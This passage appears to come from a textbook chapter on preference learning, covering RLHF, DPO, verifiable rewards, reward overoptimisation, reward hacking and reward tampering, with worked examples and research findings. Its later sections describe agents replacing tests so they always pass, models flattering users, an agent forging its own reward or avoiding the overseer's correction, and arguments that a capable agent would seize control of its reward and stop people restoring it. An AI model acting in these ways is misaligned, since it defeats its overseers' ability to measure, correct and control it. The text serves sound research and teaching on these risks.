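The optimal policy depends on the reference policy as much as on the reward. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain reply once in a million attempts, and that reply's reward is 5 higher than every other reply's. The optimal policy gives that reply only about 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, but 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$. If the reference policy never produces the reply, no reward can make the trained model produce it, because the penalty would be infinite.

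Adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, even if the constant differs between prompts. It multiplies each $\exp(r/\beta)$ by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ cancels. Comparisons between two replies to the same prompt determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, but the objective doesn't need those constants. In the previous section, a constant made the robot put off the end of its run. That can't happen here because every run has exactly one reward.

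The scale of the reward is no longer arbitrary, though. Doubling all the rewards in the example has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and raises the better reply's share from 88% to 98%. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) points out that only the ratio of the reward scale to $\beta$ matters, so developers who tune both could fix one and tune only the other.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. The standard approach is to use PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples replies and gradually adjusts the policy, with $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ as the reward.

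### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The formula for $r$ above expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, and one can fit the policy straight to the comparisons. Let $y_w$ be the reply the overseer chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $\rho(y)$ be the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the two policies' probabilities for reply $y$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

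$$-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is the cross-entropy loss used to fit a reward model, with the scaled log ratio $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the ratios are 1 and the predicted chance that an overseer prefers either reply is 50%. Once the model in the example gives the better reply 88% of the time, the difference in brackets is 1 and the prediction is 73%. If 73% of overseers do prefer that reply, the loss can't go lower. DPO therefore ends at the same policy that a perfect reward model and a perfect reinforcement learning algorithm would reach.

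Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and does so more when the current ratios rank the pair wrongly. This weighting seems important, because a simpler version of the method without it could make the model's output degenerate.

DPO still assumes that a hidden reward generates people's choices, and $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ estimates that reward from the trained model and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form loses no generality, because every set of reward functions that differ only by a constant per prompt contains exactly one with this form, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. DPO removes the separate reward network and the sampling of new replies during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes training much simpler to implement and more stable.

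In an experiment on film reviews, where a classifier supplied a known reward for positive sentiment, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO could use the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so the difference must come from how well each optimises it. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The largest models had six billion parameters, so these results are good evidence that DPO works but little evidence of which method is better for much larger models.

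The equivalence also depends on having enough data. DPO's loss involves only the replies in the dataset, and it can fall while the chosen reply becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected replies both start at 10%, and training moves them to 8% and 2%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the predicted preference for the chosen reply rises from 50% to 67%, but 10 percentage points of probability have moved to replies that nobody compared. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a decline is expected when developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen replies, as they often do. The average of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference policy's own replies starts at 0 and becomes negative as soon as the two policies differ.

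A reward model, by contrast, can score new replies that the policy produces during training, though its scores may be wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO's implicit rewards are generally worse at judging replies than explicit reward models.

### Replies, tokens and turns

The same training can also be described token by token, since a language model produces a reply one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action is the next token, and the next state is certain because it is the current state with that token added to the end. PPO works at this level. The learned reward is given only at the last token, while the penalty is divided among all the tokens, since the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

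The rewards and penalties for the tokens add up to exactly the reply-level objective only without discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, the reward at the end of a 500-token reply would count for less than 1% of its value, so a good short reply would score higher than a better long one. *From r to Q* notes that training on human preferences typically leaves $\gamma$ out.

DPO also has a token-level reading. If $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable total of later rewards minus penalties, the optimal policy satisfies

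$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

where $a$ is the next token and $s'$ the state it leads to. The right-hand side is the reward plus potential shaping with $\gamma = 1$, and it is also the token's optimal advantage, which fits the regret reading of fine-tuning discussed earlier. Comparisons of complete replies can't determine which tokens earned the reward, because shaping moves reward between tokens without changing any reply's total relative to another's. DPO settles on the version in which each token's reward already accounts for what follows it.

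To test whether these token rewards were meaningful, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. A DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters gave the altered words noticeably different rewards and the other words much the same rewards as before, although its training data compared only whole summaries. This is a handful of examples rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the model had learned which words mattered. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes later methods, such as token-level DPO, that build the division of reward among tokens into the training objective.

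The discount factor $\gamma$ matters again when the model acts more than once. Suppose a user's request is ambiguous. The model can guess, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the conversation, or ask a question, which gives no reward now but leads to an answer worth 10 on the next turn. Training that treats each reply as a complete task has $\gamma = 0$ between turns and favours guessing, unless the people comparing replies already credit the question for the answer it leads to. Asking is better whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.6 per turn.

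For an agent that browses the web or writes software, developers must also decide what counts as a step, such as a turn or a token. A discount factor of 0.99 per turn gives a reward received after 50 turns a weight of about 0.61. If those turns contain 50,000 tokens, applying the same factor per token reduces the weight to almost zero.

*From r to Q* suggests training such agents with DPO on their complete runs. The derivation relies on the next state being certain, so it doesn't carry over unchanged. A user's answer or the contents of a web page introduces luck, which affects a run's total reward but not the quality of the decisions. The log ratios measure that quality, so they would match people's comparisons exactly only if people ignored luck, and it is still unclear whether they do.

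### Whether this is still reward maximisation

The penalty depends on the policy's probabilities as well as the reply it gives, so the objective conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. In the example with two replies, a policy that always gives the better reply scores 0.65, and one that always gives the worse reply scores −0.35. If a lottery picks the first policy with probability 88% and the second otherwise, the average score is 0.53. But a single policy that gives the better reply 88% of the time scores 0.72, even though users would see the same replies equally often. Under expected utility, two options with the same distribution of outcomes must have the same value, and no mixture can be better than both of the options it combines.

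Pitis proposes to resolve the conflict by separating chance from choice. The theory concerns a close relative of the penalty, a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. Independence applies only to lotteries that the environment runs. Other axioms govern the agent's own choices:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available.
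- An action's probability depends only on how much the agent would lose if that action were no longer available.
- Better actions get higher probabilities, and improving an option never makes the choice as a whole less valuable.

If there are at least three actions and rewards are added up over time in the usual way, these axioms imply that each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by some positive number. They also imply that the value of having the choice includes an entropy bonus, which is what the agent gains from choosing for itself instead of having the environment choose for it. If two actions are each worth 1 and the bonus has a weight of 0.5, having the choice is worth about 1.35, compared with 1 for a coin toss between them.

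This shows that a consistent set of preferences can include the bonus as part of the goal, but not that anyone should hold such preferences. Pitis assumes that choice is valuable, and the axioms don't determine the weight of the bonus. For the KL penalty, Pitis only sketches the corresponding axiom, in which the ratio between two actions depends on the reference policy's probabilities.

The first axiom is also doubtful for language. If ten of eleven equally good replies are paraphrases of each other, the entropy version gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability simply because there are ten. With a KL penalty, their share depends on how the reference policy divides its probability among the eleven replies.

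On a less demanding interpretation, the goal can still be expected reward, with the penalty as a restriction on the search, much as a low discount factor can be a setting of the algorithm and not part of the task. This is possible because the policy that gives the better reply 88% of the time has the highest expected reward of all policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.33. The interpretation fits the main reason developers give for the penalty, which is that the reward model becomes unreliable far from the reference policy. It fits less well if they want varied replies for their own sake, because variety is a property of the whole distribution and no reward for single replies can express it.

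### Where the reward comes from in practice

The formula for the optimal policy works for any reward $r$, and human comparisons are only one source of $r$. They are expensive, and people struggle to judge work in areas where AI systems have surpassed them. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model judge which of two replies was less harmful while people judged which was more helpful, and trained one reward model on both sets of judgements. People contributed to the first set by writing a list of principles for the language model to apply. Zhong and colleagues describe several later variations. Some developers use the AI judge's scores directly as the reward, which avoids relying on a reward model trained on an earlier policy's replies. The judge can write out a verdict, or developers can use the probability it assigns to the token that names one of the answers.

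These methods replace the overseer's comparison, but somebody or something still has to judge each reply. A verifiable reward instead comes from a program that runs unit tests or checks a proof, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the reference policy passes 10% of the time, the optimal policy passes about 45% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. All passing answers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

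Zhong and colleagues describe process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. One way to train them without human labels is to have the language model complete the reasoning from a given step many times and count how often the final answer is correct. This score estimates the step's value, as a TAMER trainer's scores do. However, it is hard to say what makes an intermediate step correct, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found that in large-scale reinforcement learning the extra computation outweighed the benefits.

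DeepSeek's report on its R1 model credits reinforcement learning with leading the model to develop problem-solving strategies it had not been taught: "we simply provide it with the right incentives". Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) credits verifiable rewards with enabling agents to work through long sequences of actions.

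### Rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want to extend this approach well beyond mathematics and code. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its consequences. The agent then can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They propose rewards grounded in the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. People's reports can also serve as rewards if they describe consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe. According to *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated the case against relying on human data in an April 2026 interview with WIRED.

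The objection is stronger for chatbots than for preference learning in general. Christiano and colleagues' overseers watched what the robot did, so they could reward a backflip that they couldn't have performed or programmed. A person who compares two pieces of medical advice doesn't see what happens to a patient who follows either one. The limit that Silver and Sutton describe therefore depends on what people can recognise from what they are shown. Showing them results would raise that limit, even if the reward still came from comparisons.

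Silver and Sutton also recognise that a single measured signal can't serve every user. They sketch a reward function, itself a neural network, that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The combination would change over time according to the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback could direct a great deal of learning.

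Someone still has to choose what to measure. Byrnes (2025) points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that if "steps taken" means steps registered by a wearable tracker, the agent can get more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Verifiable rewards for code have the same weakness when an agent can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended.

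*Experience Is More Than Reward* argues that Silver and Sutton's proposal doesn't settle which signal should win when two conflict. For example, a user might sleep eight hours a night and walk 6,000 steps a day in one week, and sleep seven hours and walk 9,000 steps in another. If an hour of sleep counts as much as 1,000 steps, the second week is better, by 16 to 14 in thousands of steps. If it counts as much as 4,000, the first is better, by 38 to 37. Sensors can't supply that weight. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, it comes from the user's feedback, which makes user satisfaction the top-level objective and the reward once again an estimate of what a person wants. They expect trial and error to correct many mistakes in this estimate, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, as is also true when people set goals for each other.

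## Why maximising a learned reward can fail

A learned reward is an estimate of what an overseer wants, so training a policy to maximise it favours behaviour that the estimate scores too highly. This can lead to overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising with further training while the overseer's real satisfaction falls. Overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

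A badly designed reward can produce the same symptoms. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the designer rewards average speed. The self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves fast while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The fault there lies in the designer's choice of formula. A learned reward can instead be almost perfect on everything the overseer has compared and still fail on behaviour that the comparisons rarely or never included.

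### One rare mistake

Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in three ways. The true reward for each reply is how good the overseer would judge it to be after examining it properly.

| Reply | Share under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Confident nonsense | 0.1% | −4 | 6 |

The learned reward overrates the nonsense by 10 and is otherwise correct. If the training data have the same proportions, its average error is only 0.01, and it misranks about one in 500 random pairs of replies. But a policy that simply maximises it will produce nonsense every time.

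The KL penalty from the previous section delays this. The optimal policy for each penalty weight $\beta$ has the following results.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Share of nonsense | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.9% | 2.91 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 2.5% | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 6.9% | 5.07 | 4.38 |
| 0.2 | 4.38 | 59.7% | 5.60 | −0.38 |
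| 0.1 | 6.86 | 99.5% | 6.00 | −3.96 |

At first, weakening the penalty mostly replaces ordinary replies with good ones. Once few ordinary replies remain, weakening it further mostly replaces good replies with nonsense. A developer who watched only the learned reward would see improvement throughout.

Random noise in the learned reward need not make the true reward fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher learned reward then always raises the true reward too, but by a smaller amount. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the true reward rises half as much as the learned reward. A fall in true reward requires a different pattern of errors. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies unlike those in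 the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

The table shows the optimal policy, but training may not reach it. In the simplest case, policy gradient methods raise a reply's score in proportion to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. At the start, this product is about 0.45 for the good reply and 0.0055 for the nonsense, so the good reply's score rises about 80 times as fast. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that if the reward is wrong only for sufficiently rare replies, training on it for a limited time leads to almost the same policy as training on the true reward. But the threshold for "sufficiently rare" gets exponentially stricter as training goes on, so the theorem gives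 little assurance about long runs.

Shang and colleagues also show that some errors in the reward help. Training can get stuck on a mediocre reply that the model already gives often, and a reward that underrates this reply keeps the model moving towards better ones. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

### When a low training error guarantees low regret

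The regret of a policy is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the learned reward's error on the training data, and $D(y)$ the share of reply $y$ in those data. If $y^*$ is the best reply and $\hat y$ is the one with the highest learned reward, $\hat y$ can only win because the learned reward underrates $y^*$, overrates $\hat y$, or both. The regret is therefore at most the sum of the two errors:

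$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) \;\le\; |\hat r(y^*) - r(y^*)| + |\hat r(\hat y) - r(\hat y)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\min_y D(y)}.$$

In the example this bound is 0.01/0.001 = 10, and the actual regret is 9. The training error guarantees low regret if it is small compared with the rarest reply's share of the data. To guarantee a regret below 1 here, the average error would have to be below 0.001. But however small the average error, there are data sets in which some reply is so rare that the learned reward can still be disastrously wrong about it. A language model has far more possible replies than any data set can cover, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

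Developers can also use a learned reward without any training through best-of-$N$ sampling, which means sampling $N$ replies and returning the one with the highest score. In the example, the expected true reward is about 4.6 with 40 samples but about −0.7 with 1,000, because 63% of batches of 1,000 contain the nonsense. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound that grows with the reward model's largest error rather than its average error.

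Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much any method can achieve. They measure the reward model's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference policy's replies, and how well the reference policy covers the replies of a better policy $\pi^*$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

For a policy that always gives the good reply, $C$ is 1/0.1 = 10. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret much below $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Best-of-$N$ generally has a higher regret than this even with the ideal $N$, and its regret can grow like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ when $N$ is too large.

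A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence does reach the standard, up to a constant factor. This divergence depends on the squared difference between the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and 1, so the penalty is very large when a rare reply becomes common. In the example, the best possible KL penalty gives a true reward of about 4.62, and the best chi-squared penalty gives about 4.89. With either penalty, though, the policy can still choose nonsense every time if the weight is too small. The ideal weight depends on the reward model's error, which the developer may not know.

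### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring the effect with human overseers would take a great many comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead let a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters play the part of the overseer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller models. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the following curves fitted the gold reward:

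$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. In both, $b$ determines how soon the gold reward starts to fall, and $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Above that number, more data led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. A larger language model gained less than a smaller one from training against the same reward model, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

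These curves are the classic evidence for overoptimisation, but the experiment uses a large gold model in place of a human overseer. It measures how far the small models depart from the gold model, which leaves out any difference between an overseer's answers and what the overseer wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods like DPO, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. These methods have no separate reward model, so removing it doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

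Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. They treat the true reward of each reply as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparisons reveal nothing about replies they don't include, and $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ replies. If a fraction $p$ of replies is relevant to any given prompt, a policy with KL divergence $K$ can gain at most

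$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The returns to data diminish quickly. With $p$ at 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data from about 3.3σ to 4.5σ. The formula also suggests that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since going further risks overoptimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels contained no noise, the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. The researchers used no human judges, and they selected or reweighted replies from a fixed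 model instead of using reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to full training runs.

### Rewards that are wrong but harmless

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom. This pair is unhackable if the robot cannot randomise which rooms it cleans. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

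Even the first reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 50%, scores 0.5 on the reward, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic with probability 40% scores 0.4. But the second policy is worth 1.4 to the owner, and the first only 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so a policy can always give up a little of what the reward measures to gain much more of what it leaves out.

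This rules out any guarantee that a nearly correct reward is safe however it is optimised. It doesn't show that training will go wrong, because the definition covers every pair of policies, including ones that no training run would reach. If the robot can choose from only finitely many policies, some useful unhackable rewards always exist.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what developers worry about. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before preference training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. In the example with three replies, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 is overoptimisation but not hacking, because the model is still far better than it was before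 training. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 is hacking, because the model becomes worse than it was before training.

### Fresh comparisons

Collecting comparisons throughout training addresses the cause directly, because overoptimisation makes the overrated behaviour common. The Pong runs that ended in endless rallies lacked this step. In the example, about two of 2,000 replies from the reference policy would be nonsense, compared with about 1,200 of 2,000 from the policy at $\beta = 0.2$, which overseers could hardly miss.

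Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round.

Where the new comparisons come from also matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound on regret that depends on how well the newly judged replies cover a path of policies, from the one the learned reward produces to the one the true reward would produce. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use a similar idea to repair handwritten rewards. They train a policy on the handwritten reward, collect comparisons between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and learn a correction to add to the reward. They design the correction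 to leave the reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly, and to favour lowering the score of the worse behaviour where it doesn't. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, including a traffic simulation, this took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a simulated overseer.

Fresh comparisons have the clearest rationale of the three remedies here, because only they correct the reward. They still depend on overseers recognising the bad behaviour.

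### Distrusting uncertain rewards

Another approach is to lower the learned reward where it is uncertain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the principle for choosing between options tried different numbers of times. An option with few trials can look best by luck, so one should pick the option with the highest lower confidence bound. If the learned reward is 6 ± 5 for a nonsense reply and 5 ± 0.5 for a good one, the lower bounds are 1 and 4.5, so this rule selects the good reply.

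The uncertainty is hard to measure. A common method is to train an ensemble of reward models and use their disagreement as the measure. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which this reduced overoptimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, and if they all rate the nonsense at 6, there is no disagreement to penalise.

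*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement between annotators into a measure of uncertainty, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds. The annotators were simulated. The method also assumes that the reward is never badly wrong where measured uncertainty is low, which is false when mistakes are shared.

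One can also train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but with the pessimistic reward it did better without the penalty, apparently because the penalty excluded some good policies along with the bad.

### Staying close to the reference policy

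The standard remedy is to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for the chi-squared divergence. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the base policy's behaviour, and measure each reward's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

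$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{learned improvement} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the correlation is 0.9 and the learned reward improves by 2, the true reward improves by at least 1.74 when the divergence is 1. When the divergence is 25, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The divergence here compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action there, not just how they act in a given state. These two comparisons gave very different results in a simulation of insulin treatment where the proxy put too much weight on cost. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes behaviour only a little, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

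| Training in the insulin simulation | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

For a chatbot that gives one reply, the two ways of measuring the divergence are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test used a larger reward model as the true reward. The score was 16.37 before training and fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, so using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them. The scores with a penalty are for the best weight in each case, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to guess.

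### Exploits in language models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models exploit their rewards. When the reward comes from human comparisons, models learn to write at length, sound authoritative and agree with the user, because people tended to prefer replies with these features. When another AI judges the replies, the model can exploit that AI's biases instead.

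Verifiable rewards have flaws too. As the previous section mentioned, a model can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, and an agent can replace its tests. Even intact tests cover only some of what a program should do. Shang and colleagues show that giving partial credit can also hold back a model's progress towards fully correct answers if the model is much more likely to produce partly correct ones.

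Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking is inevitable when a single number represents many human values, and that it gets worse as models become more capable. The first claim is too strong if it means that every error in a reward does harm, since Shang and colleagues prove that some errors are harmless or even useful. On the claim about capability, Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. But they added that neither was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that were. As the first section mentioned, some leading models now reason about their grader, so these 2022 results are weak evidence about those models.

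## When the agent can influence the overseer

Even a perfectly accurate learned reward would not prevent one kind of failure. The overseer, the camera and the computer that stores the reward function are part of the world the agent acts on, so the agent may be able to raise its reward by changing them.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering. It distinguishes tampering from gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward without changing the process that produces it. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by sending itself a forged software update that always awards the maximum. It can also tamper with the function's inputs. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. Most of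 the paper's examples are imaginary, but some versions of Super Mario have a real bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score.

### Three objectives and one decision

In Everitt and colleagues' running example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The overseer wants only diamonds there, so the intended reward is +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The robot's reward has these signs reversed by mistake. If the robot passes the overseer, the overseer corrects the mistake. The robot can also flip either sign by standing on a switch.

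In a small version, there are two rocks and one diamond, and the robot delivers whatever its reward favours after its first move. The table shows the three branches of its decision.

| First move | Reward afterwards | Delivered | Score by the later reward | Score by the present reward | Score by what the overseer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the diamond switch | +1 for everything | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | **3** | 1 | −1 |
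| Avoid the overseer | Unchanged | 2 rocks | 2 | **2** | −2 |
| Visit the overseer | Corrected | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | **1** |

Each column has a different winner. If $\theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$, $k$ is the present step and $\theta_*$ is what the overseer wants, the three objectives are

$$\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_t), \qquad \sum_t R(s_t;\theta_k), \qquad \sum_t R(s_t;\theta_*).$$

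A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises future approval, however it comes about. Even without the switches, a robot that could talk the overseer into praising rocks as well as diamonds would have the same reason to do it.

### Judging plans by the present reward

An agent with the second objective gains nothing from the switch, but it still avoids correction. It resembles the sophisticated gym-goer from an earlier section, who planned around a future change of mind.

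A naive version of the agent is also possible, which plans as if its current reward function will govern everything it does later. This robot expects to deliver two rocks on every branch, so it values all three branches at 2 and takes the shortest route. If the overseer happens to be on that route, the overseer corrects the reward function and the robot delivers the diamond. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, assuming that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption would fail if other agents inspected the robot's reward function before deciding whether to cooperate with it.

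The naive robot doesn't protect its reward from accidents either, and it doesn't prepare for corrections. It might spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area and the next hour pushing them out.

Tampering with inputs needs a different remedy. Suppose the robot can tape a picture of a diamond over its camera lens. This would raise a reward computed from the camera image, but not one computed from the robot's beliefs about where the diamonds are, as long as the robot remembers putting the picture there. But a reward function based on beliefs must interpret the robot's internal representation correctly, and a change to that representation could alter the reward even if nothing in the world had changed.

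### The argument that a capable agent would intervene

Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. Later work explains how the mismatch could lead an agent to interfere with its reward. Written out, the argument has four premises:

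1. The agent chooses actions because it predicts that they will bring high reward over a long time.
2. It recognises that its reward comes from a physical process, or at least takes this possibility seriously.
3. Some course of action would give it control over that process.
4. Taking control would bring more reward over its horizon than doing the task, even allowing for the delay and the risk of failure.

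If all four hold, an agent that plans well will take control. It will also have a reason to stop people from restoring the original arrangement, since doing so would lower its future reward. Everitt and colleagues use a method that traces possible causes through a diagram. This method can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, so they claim only that a standard agent *may* have an incentive to tamper.

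The second premise is the least obvious. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent that is supposed to put one apricot on a plate, and an observer who rewards it by pressing a button. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with it being rewarded for the apricot or for the button press. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can refute the button-press explanation, since even a reward given for doing what the observer wants arrives as a signal. The agent can still test that explanation by getting the button pressed without an apricot on the plate. If it is rewarded, it has learned that it can earn reward without doing the task.

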